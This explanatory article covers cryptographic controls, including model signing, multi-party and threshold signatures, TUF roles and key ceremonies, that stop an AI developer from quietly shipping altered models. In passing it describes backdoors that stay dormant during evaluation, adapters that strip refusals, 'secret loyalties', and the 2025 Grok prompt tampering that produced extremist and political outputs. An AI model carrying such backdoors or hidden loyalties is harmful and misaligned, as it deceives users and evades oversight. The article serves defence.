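# Technical controls that stop a developer unilaterally shipping modified AI models

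## What a developer releases, and who might force a change

Controls on the release of AI models are technical measures that keep a developer from replacing a model without someone else's agreement. Most come from software security, where engineers built them to protect programs on the way from the maker to the user. They include digital signatures, signing arrangements that need several people, public records of every release, and hardware that reports which program it has loaded. A developer that holds the only signing key for its models, or runs the only servers, can replace a model with an altered one without anyone's agreement. So can anyone who can order, threaten or bribe the right people inside the developer.

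Security researchers call the property at stake integrity. *AI Integrity*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. A change ordered by the head of a company is authorised, so the definition covers it only if the company keeps it secret. Customers may still object to a change that the company announces.

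### The parts of a released system

A company that offers a chatbot or a coding assistant releases a bundle of files, though people speak of "the model". Here, "artefact" means any file that determines how the released system behaves.

The largest artefacts a developer releases are the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, often many billions. The developer also releases the tokenizer, a table that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because the weights operate only on numbers. If someone swaps the entries for "allow" and "deny", the same weights will process each word as the other. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that the software combines with the weights when it runs the model. Developers use adapters to specialise a model with little computation. An adapter less than a hundredth the size of the weights can remove a model's trained refusals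 without changing the weights on the disk.

Another artefact is the system prompt, which AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes as "the hidden text that precedes every consumer interaction with a language model". It typically sets out the chatbot's role, what it should help with and what it should decline. The serving code joins this text to the user's words, runs the weights, picks each piece of the answer in turn and applies any filters. It can also send one customer's requests to a different model. Training data are artefacts too because they shape the weights, but developers seldom ship them.

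A developer can change how a model answers some questions by editing its system prompt, without retraining it. In August, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a notice from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about US export controls on Anthropic's models. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so the notice was its only built-in source on them. The notice instructs the model to confirm that the suspension happened and to point users to a linked statement. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* argues that the effects of prompts vary with phrasing, context and model, so a published prompt is evidence of what a developer intends but only a weak guarantee of what the model will do.

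### Three ways of delivering a model

How much a recipient can check depends on where the files end up.

| Delivery | What the recipient holds | What the recipient can check | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Every file the developer publishes | Each bit of those files, and whether other people received the same ones | Nothing in a copy that someone has already downloaded |
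| Model installed on a customer's system | The files, sometimes in encrypted form | Whether each file matches the version the customer accepted, and how a new version performs before it goes live | Whatever the update arrangement allows |
| Model served from the developer's own machines | None of the files | The answers | Everything, at any time, for all accounts or for one |

The same weights can reach people in more than one of these ways. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its assessment *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of their leading models, so anyone running a copy could set the system prompt. Users of the two companies' own hosted services could not see the prompt.

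Observing a hosted model's answers is a poor substitute for having its files. Serving code usually picks words partly at random, so an unaltered model can answer the same question differently each time. Consistent answers are also little evidence that a model is unaltered. Dave Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at IAPS, points out that a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger, can stay dormant throughout an evaluation.

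### Hashes, signatures and who holds the key

Suppose a developer has a model with 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers in its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, and the developer stores them in 28 files of 5 GB each. A customer who has installed the model wants to know whether the files are the ones the developer meant to send.

The first tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If someone alters a single parameter of the invented model, one of the 28 hashes changes completely and the other 27 stay the same. If someone rewrites the system prompt instead, all 28 stay the same, so a check of the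 weights alone will miss the change.

A hash can show that two files are identical. It cannot show who approved them, and for that developers use a digital signature:

1. The developer generates two linked numbers: a signing key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone.
2. It calculates the hash of the file and uses the signing key to compute a signature from that hash.
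3. The recipient's verifier, the program or device that refuses whatever fails the check, calculates the hash of the file that arrived.
4. The verifier uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the hash. Without the signing key, an attacker has no practical way to make one that fits.

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed this exact file, but not what the file does or whether the signer acted freely.

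Ordinary code signing, as phone and computer makers practise it, works well enough despite that limit. It assumes that the maker is honest and that the attacker, who sits between maker and user, can tamper with the file but has no key. Here the controls have to constrain the maker itself. If the invented developer alters its weights under orders and signs the result, every verifier will accept it.

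The same difficulty affects a sensible proposal from Banerjee. To guard against attackers who reach the deployment machines and swap the real weights for poisoned ones, he recommends signed records of how a model was trained and regular checks of the running weights against a reference hash. These measures should catch an intruder who can replace the weights but not the reference hash, but a developer that keeps the hash on its own systems can replace both. Similarly, a developer that can update the verifier remotely, or runs it on its own servers, decides what the verifier refuses.

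For this reason, the invented developer has five key holders, where most companies would have one. The protection they give depends on how many must sign, who they are, and who is pressuring them.

### Four sources of pressure

An unwanted change can start with a lone employee, the head of the company, an outside criminal or a government, and these actors differ in what they can command.

An employee acting alone has the access to change a model but not the authority. The standard remedy is to require a colleague's approval, which works as long as the software enforces the rule and the colleague actually reviews the change.

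The head of a company can order a colleague to approve a release, dismiss one who refuses, or rewrite the approval rule. If all five hypothetical key holders are employees, having five of them offers limited protection against the head of the company.

An outside criminal has no access or authority and has to get both from someone who does. Banerjee sketches a scenario in which foreign intelligence officers use forged emails to obtain engineers' credentials. A gang could do the same, or could threaten or bribe a key holder. Requiring more people to sign helps here, because the attacker then has to reach that many people.

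A government can direct an order at the whole company, penalize refusal and, in some countries, forbid the recipient to talk about the order. Five key holders in one country may all receive it on the same day. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. An order to ship an altered model would go further than a suspension. The FBI made that kind of demand in 2016, when it wanted Apple to write special software for a locked iPhone. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model shows that officials also press developers over how their systems may behave.

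A pressured developer is one that someone orders, threatens or bribes into releasing an artefact it would otherwise withhold. Corporate security plans do not necessarily cover this case. For example, xAI (2026), the company behind the Grok chatbot, lists in its risk framework the actors its security must withstand: sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors". The list does not include the company's own head or a lawful order, unless "other foreseeable actors" is read very broadly.

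### Who receives the change, and who knows

In a general release, the developer sends the same artefact to everyone. In a targeted release, it sends an altered artefact to chosen recipients and the ordinary one to everyone else. The difference matters mostly for detection. When millions of people use an altered system, somebody will probably notice odd behaviour and publicise it. A single ministry or newspaper with its own altered copy has nothing to compare it with unless it can check its files against other recipients' files.

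Developers often have legitimate reasons to treat customers differently. In an earlier version of its framework, xAI (2025) reserved the right to let its models answer otherwise restricted requests from vetted users, such as safety auditors and large enterprise customers. A control that forbade all differences between customers would forbid this. It is more practical to require every version to leave a trace that outsiders can see.

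A developer can also make changes openly or secretly. Anthropic's export-control notice was general and open, since the company publishes its chat prompts. Openness lets customers object or leave, but it does not by itself stop the change. A secret, targeted release is the hardest to catch, especially if the model has a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or organization.

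### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

In 2025 xAI twice acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission. In February the chatbot briefly suppressed sources critical of Donald Trump and of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a post he later deleted, Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed this to an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison reproduces a screenshot of the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

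The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok's reply bot on the social network X began answering unrelated questions with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints the company's statement in full. According to xAI, an unauthorised modification had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI therefore had a review process, but at least one person could bypass it. The company did not name that person or explain how the change got through.

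xAI promised three things: to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change; to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review; and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did begin to publish its prompts, but less than eight weeks later the arrangement largely failed its first test. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's account that an update on 7 July to code upstream of the bot altered its behaviour, and Grok began to post antisemitic material. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The company traced the behaviour to instructions such as "you are not afraid to offend people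 who are politically correct", which were live for 16 hours, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Nobody has shown that this was sabotage, and xAI presented it as a faulty update. But Willison could not find the quoted instruction in the history of xAI's published prompts. He judged the company's manual process for updating the public copy inadequate, and suggested updating the copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

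The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, credits xAI with releasing its prompts regularly but dates the last update to December 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI left its prompts unchanged for those five months or changed them without publishing the new versions. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat systems, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's repository unless he regarded it as lapsed. Even a complete repository would not prove that xAI's servers were using the published prompts.

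There is even less evidence about the other two promises. The 16 hours in July suggest that the monitoring worked poorly, although xAI's framework of June 2026 provides for real-time alerts and for watching public comments on X. The same framework describes role-based access controls and lists system prompts among the company's safeguards, but it contains no commitment to publish the prompts and no rule on who must review changes to them.

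## Recording and signing exactly what is released

A customer can object to a changed model only if someone has recorded exactly what the original contained. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for such records called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), a single OMS signature covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. The format works with any type of model file and models of any size.

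### From the files to a signed bundle

The developer with the 140 GB model would go through the first four of these steps, and each recipient the last two:

1. The signing software hashes each file in the model's folder. It can also cut very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same text.
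3. It signs the manifest.
4. It packs the manifest, the signature and whatever a recipient needs to check them, such as a public key, into a small separate file called a bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The recipient's verifier checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected signer.
6. The verifier hashes the files on the recipient's disk and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the whole check fail.

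A developer could instead sign each of the 28 weight files separately, but then an attacker could combine validly signed files from different releases. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason to sign the list. Treating the whole model as one block would force a recipient who needs only part of it to download and hash everything.

A shortened manifest for the example might look like this, with invented hashes cut to their first and last four characters:

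```
model        example-70b, release 3
root hash    c41f...9a07

weights-01-of-28.safetensors     7be2...10d4
weights-02-of-28.safetensors     e09a...5c3b
(25 more weight files)
weights-28-of-28.safetensors     31d8...f6a2
config.json                      5a77...be19
tokenizer.json                   d203...480c
chat_template.txt                96fe...27b1
```

The configuration file describes the model's internal layout, and the chat template specifies how to join the turns of a conversation into one text. The root hash, computed over the whole list, identifies the release in 64 characters, so two customers can check whether they received the same files by comparing hashes over the telephone.

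### Three changes and what the verifier reports

Altering one weight changes one of the 28 hashes, which makes the check fail. Deleting a file also makes it fail. Red Hat's engineers signed a small IBM model, removed its configuration file and ran the check again, and the tool reported "Signature mismatch".

An adapter added to the model's folder after signing is harder to catch. All 31 listed files still match, but the standard tool fails the check by default because the folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change notes, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unsigned files, and the check will succeed if the recipient turns it on. The same version records in the signature which files the signer left out, and the verifier can then skip them automatically. Recipients should read that list, because otherwise the signer chooses which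 files go unchecked.

The verifier hashes only the folder that the recipient names, so it misses an adapter stored in a different folder. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that adapters need their own check, which also ties them to the base model. The developer could do this with a second signed manifest that lists the adapter's hash next to the root hash of the base model's weights.

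Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, the 140 GB shrink to about 35 GB. Every weight file changes, so the original signature is useless for the new files. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants anyone who quantises, fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model to sign the result anew. Its guidance, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), sets out three levels of maturity:

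| Level | What the signer records | What a customer with a quantised copy learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The files and who signed them | Who signed the quantised copy |
| 2 | Also a link to the signed model from which this one derives | Which original the signer claims to have converted |
| 3 | Also structured statements about how the model was made and tested, which the customer's software can compare with a policy | Whether the claimed history meets the customer's rules |

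At every level, the customer relies on the signer's claim about the conversion unless someone else can repeat it, and at present almost nobody can. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 repositories within the study's scope, none included enough information for a third party to rebuild the files bit for bit.

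The cause seems to be poor record-keeping more than quantisation itself. Liu and Tsai next tried four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced none of the files in a common four-bit format. They then worked out two missing settings, one for how the build rounds certain arithmetic and one for the precision of each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. They could not recreate a calibration file that guides the rounding, so a publisher has to ship that file and include its hash.

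### Long-lived keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS lets the signer choose the type of key. The main options differ in what a recipient must know in advance and what an outsider must steal to forge a signature.

| Method | What the recipient must know | What an outsider needs to forge a release |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The developer's public key | The signing key |
| Certificate | Which authority to trust and which name to expect | The signing key, or a false certificate from the authority |
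| Sigstore identity | Which account and which login service to expect | Control of the account, the login service or the certificate authority |

A long-lived key is the simplest option, but anyone who steals it can sign with it until recipients stop accepting it. The developer can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request. A certificate is a statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a named organisation. It saves the developer from delivering its public key to every customer, but customers then also depend on the authority.

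Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free signing services, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. An employee or an automated training job logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log, so recipients can check the signature even after the certificate expires.

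The recipient has to specify which account the verifier should accept, because otherwise a valid signature from any account would pass. IBM signs its Granite models this way, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives users a particular IBM email address and a login service on IBM's own domain to check for.

This arrangement leaves a thief no lasting key to steal, but it does little to protect against pressure on the developer. A company that runs its own login service can give the signing account to anyone, and its head can order an administrator to do so. Sigstore argues that the log lets a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name, but that works if the company wants to notice. When the company itself has signed under orders, only outsiders who watch the log have a reason to report it.

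All three methods also let a single signer approve a release unless the developer requires several signers.

### What belongs in the manifest

The manifest should list every artefact in the release. In the example, that means adding the system prompt, the adapters, the serving code and any filter rules to the 31 files above.

Publishers commonly sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments in which they sign, for example, the weights or a packaged program, but leave templates and wrapper code unsigned because people treat them as editable. The study's attack worked through those unsigned files. Signing the complete bundle and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the study found this to be rare on open model hubs. A signature over the weights alone would also not have detected the 2025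 changes to Grok's prompt.

Developers have a practical reason to leave prompts and serving code out of the manifest. They change these far more often than the weights, sometimes within a day, and don't want to rehash 140 GB of weights each time they add a sentence to the prompt. They can avoid this with a second manifest that lists the prompt, the serving code, the filters and the root hash of the weights. The developer signs a new version whenever any of these changes. If the prompt contains the date or a user's name, the developer can sign the template and the code that fills it in.

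The developer can also sign hashes of its training data. This commits it to a claim about which data it used, but showing that it trained on those data requires other methods.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA's signature on one of these models, a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, shows that NVIDIA released those files. To check that the files match what Meta trained, a customer would also need Meta's signature.

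IBM still calls its signing of Granite models experimental. Sigstore designed its software so that Hugging Face and Google's Kaggle could build it in and check models on upload, but signing remains optional for most publishers. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face, two registries of ordinary software and one of packaged applications. It found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality.

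Recipients seem to check signatures less often than publishers provide them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement when servers download models "remains manual". Red Hat ships an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The add-on checks a model's signature before the program using it starts, but operators have to install it and label the programs they want it to cover.

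There seems to be no published count of how many recipients verify model signatures. The nearest measurement is in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), which tested six models on installing research software. The assistants opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and checked none of it. The most expensive hosted model, at 70 times the price of the cheapest, did no better. The study recommends building the check into the installer so that it doesn't depend on the assistant. Model files and research software are different markets, but the same remedy probably applies to human operators, who also skip optional steps.

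### The cost of checking large models

Verifying a model takes time, which can be an excuse for skipping the check. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model at upload, when someone chooses it for an application and when someone builds another model from it. CoSAI would ideally add a check just before the weights are loaded from disk into memory, because an intruder can alter a file after an earlier check.

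Ordinary tools hash files on a computer's main processor. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that this can take several minutes for a 100 GB model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that it took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and filled 8.6 GB in their tests. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. A customer who installs a new version every month can wait that long, but a data centre that starts extra copies whenever demand rises may not want to.

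Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU, the chip that runs the model. SHA-256 normally runs sequentially because each step uses the previous step's result. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This final hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the developer has to sign hashes computed the same way.

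Gan and Ghodsi measured GPU hashing speeds 11 to 269 times those of the main processor, using the fastest of their three memory layouts. The largest speedup was for SHA-3, another hash method. SHA-256 gains less because modern processors have special instructions for it, but it still ran up to 30 times faster on a workstation GPU and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre model. A thirtyfold speedup would cut seven minutes of hashing to about 14 seconds. Hashing GPT2-XL took 54 MB of extra memory.

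The gain may not be that large for the example. GPT2-XL was the biggest model Gan and Ghodsi tried, and 140 GB of weights would not fit on the 48 GB card they used for most tests. The comparison also somewhat favours the GPU, because the baseline hashed the model as one stream, whereas a main processor can hash several of the 28 separate files at once.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, claim that a similar design takes less than a millisecond to hash each gigabyte. That would be more than a terabyte per second, roughly the full speed at which they say a GPU can read its memory, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Their stronger argument is that checking on the GPU is more secure, because it covers the copy of the weights that will actually run and so removes the interval between checking and use.

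Even for large models, the time verification takes is a weak reason to skip it. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the verification is secure and honest, and a developer under pressure may be neither.

### A signature on bad content

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends that customers treat signed statements as claims and reduce their trust in anyone who makes a false one. This gives an honest company a reason to be careful, but the loss of trust comes only after someone discovers the false claim, and a company under a secret order may have no choice but to make one.

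In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders inserted their code while the company was building an update, and SolarWinds signed the result itself. CoSAI cites the attack as a warning about leaked keys, but a better-protected key would have made no difference. Protecting the key would not help either if someone had trained a backdoor into the weights before the developer computed the first hash.

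A signature also does not prevent a targeted release, because the developer can sign one manifest for the public and another for a single ministry, and both signatures will verify.

### A verifier from the developer

The other weakness is the verifier. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* (2024) points out that signatures work well for automatic updates because the publisher supplies the updater and knows exactly who should sign. But a developer that supplies the verifier could, under pressure, ship one that accepts a second key, skips certain files or approves everything.

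A verifier that approves everything can be hard to notice, because users see the same message as before. A bug caused this in version 1.0.0 of the OMS command-line tool, released in April 2025, which reported success even after a failed check. Version 1.0.1 fixed it. An operator whose server loaded a model only if the tool reported success would have had no protection, and no sign of trouble until someone tested the tool with a bad file.

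The source of the public key matters just as much. NVIDIA's instructions have the customer download the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's service. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, and a customer who downloads a new certificate for each check would not notice. It is safer to save the certificate once and compare it with other customers' copies. If the key later changes, the check will at least fail, and the developer will have to explain why.

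Customers who hold the files do not have to rely on the developer's verifier. OMS is an open format, so they can use another supplier's tool or write their own. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents a library that customers can build into their own systems, although its package listing still labels it as alpha software. NVIDIA advises users to check the hash of the tool before installing it. Customers can catch the crudest failures by changing one byte in a copy of the model and confirming that the verifier rejects it. They should repeat this test after every update to the verifier.

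## Requiring several parties to sign

A developer that wants to give up the power to ship a model alone has to require other people's agreement before release. It can do this in three ways, which differ mostly in who can disable this requirement.

| Arrangement | What the recipient's verifier checks | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule in the company's own software | One signature from the company | An administrator of that software, or anyone who can give the administrator orders |
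| Several separate signatures | Whether enough of the listed keys have signed | Whoever can change the verifier's list of keys |
| One threshold signature | One signature under one public key | Whoever can change that public key, or anyone with a copy of the whole signing key |

### Approval rules inside the company

An approval rule takes little effort to set up. The system that stores the prompts can hold back a new version until two colleagues have approved it, and the release software then signs the result with the company's key. This helps protect against a lone employee and careless mistakes. But the signature is the same if an administrator briefly turns the rule off, so a customer who verifies it can't tell whether two people approved the change.

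IAPS recommends multi-party authorisation before any model goes into production, and independent verification that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. It also recommends that the developer log who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model was meant to behave. It wants several people to authorise changes to training data and to the filters that remove poisoned data, since an attacker who cannot swap the weights may still corrupt what the next model learns.

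The recommendation does not specify whether the approvers may all work for the developer. This is a significant gap because IAPS itself warns that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

xAI's statements leave a similar gap. After the Grok incident of May 2025 the company promised checks that would keep employees from changing the prompt without review, but its framework of June 2026 does not say who has to approve such a change. Neither statement lets a customer find out whether anyone reviewed the prompt now in use.

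### Several separate signatures

The developer can instead publish five public keys, one per holder, and state that a release needs three signatures. Each holder signs the manifest on their own machine, and the verifier counts the valid signatures from different keys.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, chose this method because it is simple to build and avoids attacks on the joint key set-up that more elaborate schemes need. They note that the signatures take up more space as signers are added. This is negligible for a model with 140 GB of weights, since five 64-byte signatures total 320 bytes.

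Customers can see who signed and ask each holder to confirm their public key. They should put those keys directly in the verifier. If the verifier accepts any certificate in a holder's name, a government can compel a certificate authority to issue a false one, a risk that Samuel and colleagues discuss. Anyone planning to apply pressure can also see whom to approach.

### Splitting a secret

A threshold signature takes several people to make but looks like one person's signature. It relies on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Secret sharing divides a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it, while fewer than t learn nothing about it.

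A 2-of-3 split uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Take the secret 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means that the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 13 counts as 2. Whoever splits the secret picks a random slope, here 3, and gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the three holders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

```
f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
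f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which counts as 2
f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which counts as 5
```

Holders 1 and 2 see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step. That change of −8 counts as 3, so one step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 2 gives −4, which counts as 7. Holders 1 and 3 see the line go from 10 to 5 in two steps. That change of −5 counts as 6, so each step is 3 and the secret is again 7.

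Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one such line. A secret of 4, for example, would need a slope of 6.

To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola and two do not.

### How FROST signs without assembling the key

With secret sharing alone, someone has to combine the shares to sign, and that person then has the whole key and can keep a copy. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies a method in which each holder computes part of the signature and nobody ever rebuilds the key.

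FROST doesn't specify how the holders get their shares of the key, but Connolly and colleagues mention two ways. In the first, a trusted dealer generates the key, hands out the shares and deletes everything. If the developer is the dealer, it can keep a copy and sign alone from then on, and its signatures will look the same as those the holders make together. A control meant to bind the developer therefore needs the second way, distributed key generation. Each holder draws a secret curve and sends every other holder the point at that holder's position. Each holder then adds up the points for their own position, including the one from their own curve, and the total is their share of a key that nobody has ever seen.

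Suppose holders 1 and 2 from the example want to sign a manifest. A coordinator, who may be the developer, passes messages between them.

1. In the first round, each holder picks two random numbers, called nonces, and keeps them secret. They send the coordinator a commitment to each nonce, which is a number computed from it that does not reveal it.
2. In the second round, the coordinator sends both holders the manifest and all the commitments. Each holder checks the manifest and mixes their two nonces into one, using a factor that depends on the manifest and on everyone's commitments. This ties their contribution to this one signing session. They also hash the manifest together with the public key and the combined commitments, which gives a number called the challenge.
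3. Each holder computes a signature share from the mixed nonce, their key share and the challenge, and sends it to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator adds the signature shares and checks the result before publishing it.

In step 3 each holder multiplies their key share by a number that depends only on which holders are taking part. For holders 1 and 2 the multipliers are 2 and −1, because 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which counts as 7. If the mixed nonces are 5 and 9 and the challenge is 4, the calculation goes like this:

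```
holder 1:     5 + 2 × 10 × 4 = 85, which counts as 8
holder 2:     9 − 1 × 2 × 4  = 1
signature:    8 + 1          = 9

one signer with the whole key, 7, and the nonce 5 + 9 = 14, which counts as 3:
              3 + 7 × 4      = 31, which counts as 9
```

The two results agree, although neither holder learned the other's share and nobody computed the 7.

The verifier doesn't have the key or the nonces, so it works with disguised versions of them. In this toy example, disguising a number means raising 2 to that power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. The key 7 becomes the public key 13, and the combined nonce 3 becomes 8. The verifier recomputes the challenge, 4, and then calculates 2⁹ on one side and 8 × 13⁴ on the other. Both leave a remainder of 6, so the signature is valid. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying all eleven possibilities, but a real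 key has about 2²⁵² possible values.

The holders have to delete their nonces after use, because reusing them can reveal a holder's key share. A dishonest coordinator learns no secrets and cannot forge a signature, but can prevent one from being produced. Any chosen holder can also do this by refusing to take part, and the coordinator then has to start again with someone else.

One version of FROST produces ordinary Ed25519 signatures, a widely used type that existing verifiers can check without modification. Customers cannot tell from the signature whether five people share the key or one person holds it, so they have to ask the holders whether they took part in generating it. Any three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme can also pool their shares and rebuild the key, after which one person can sign alone. When a holder leaves, the others can issue themselves new shares of the same key, but three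 old shares will still work together if former holders kept them.

RFC 9591 is the consensus of a research group rather than an internet standard, and FROST would not withstand an attack by a large quantum computer. Separate signatures are the better choice for the developer in the example because they show who signed and let the verifier apply different rules to different holders. FROST makes more sense where a verifier has room for only one key, or where the holders need to stay anonymous.

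### Roles and thresholds in The Update Framework

With separate signatures, someone has to maintain the list of keys. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, does this with a root file that lists the trusted keys for each role and how many of them must sign, according to its *Roles and metadata*. Samuel and colleagues presented TUF in their paper, and its design grew out of the updater for Tor, an anonymity network.

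| Role | What its signatures cover | Threshold for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of every role, including its own | 4-of-5 |
| Targets | The hash and size of every released file | 3-of-5 |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the signed lists belong together | One key |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | One key, on a connected machine |

The thresholds follow the advice of Samuel and colleagues, who found that the root and targets roles gain most from having several signers. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new releases from customers for a while but cannot make them install anything. Samuel and colleagues also warn that keys stored together offer only the protection of a single key, which would apply to five holders who kept theirs in the same cloud account.

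A key holder who signs under orders is as dangerous as a stolen key. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. For example, in 2008 an intruder at Red Hat got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, signed with the company's key, although Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key itself safe.

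### Replacing the root keys

Key holders change jobs, lose devices and die, so the list of keys has to change. TUF updates the list with a new root file, which each verifier accepts only if a threshold of the old root keys and a threshold of the new ones have signed it. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two signatures from the keys in version 1 and three from its own. The version number must go up by exactly one. A machine that has been switched off for two years downloads each root file it missed and checks them in order, so it can trace the current keys back to those it originally trusted.

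Requiring old keys to sign new ones is safe only while an attacker has fewer old keys than the number required. In August 2008, intruders broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have had.

Requiring several signatures offers little protection if one person can replace the signing keys. Suppose a release needs signatures from three of five key holders, but the head of security alone has the root key. If ordered to, that person can sign a root file that lists five new keys, all stored on one laptop. Every verifier will accept the new list, and then an altered model signed with three of those keys. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the device-software company Foundries.io, describes a milder version of this arrangement.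 Production releases there need two signatures, but anyone with the root key can generate a replacement for a lost release key. This helps with recovery after an accident, but someone could also exploit it by pressuring a person who holds the root key.

For this reason the example has a higher threshold for the root than for releases. A root change can wait a week for a holder to come back from holiday. But if two of the five root keys are permanently lost, nobody can change the list again, and the developer has to send customers a new verifier by some other route, which a pressured developer could also use. The holders should therefore replace a lost root key immediately, while four remain.

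### The DNS root key ceremony

The internet has had a system of this kind for years. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures protect its records, and the chain of signatures ends in a single key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates DNS, is responsible for that key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven people, called Crypto Officers, to activate the hardware that contains the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate PTI, which operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a physical key to open a safe-deposit box, which gives access to the credentials for signing. The officers also watch the signing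 ceremony and report on it to the wider internet community. ICANN's *Inside the Room* says that the ceremonies usually take place four times a year and follow published procedures.

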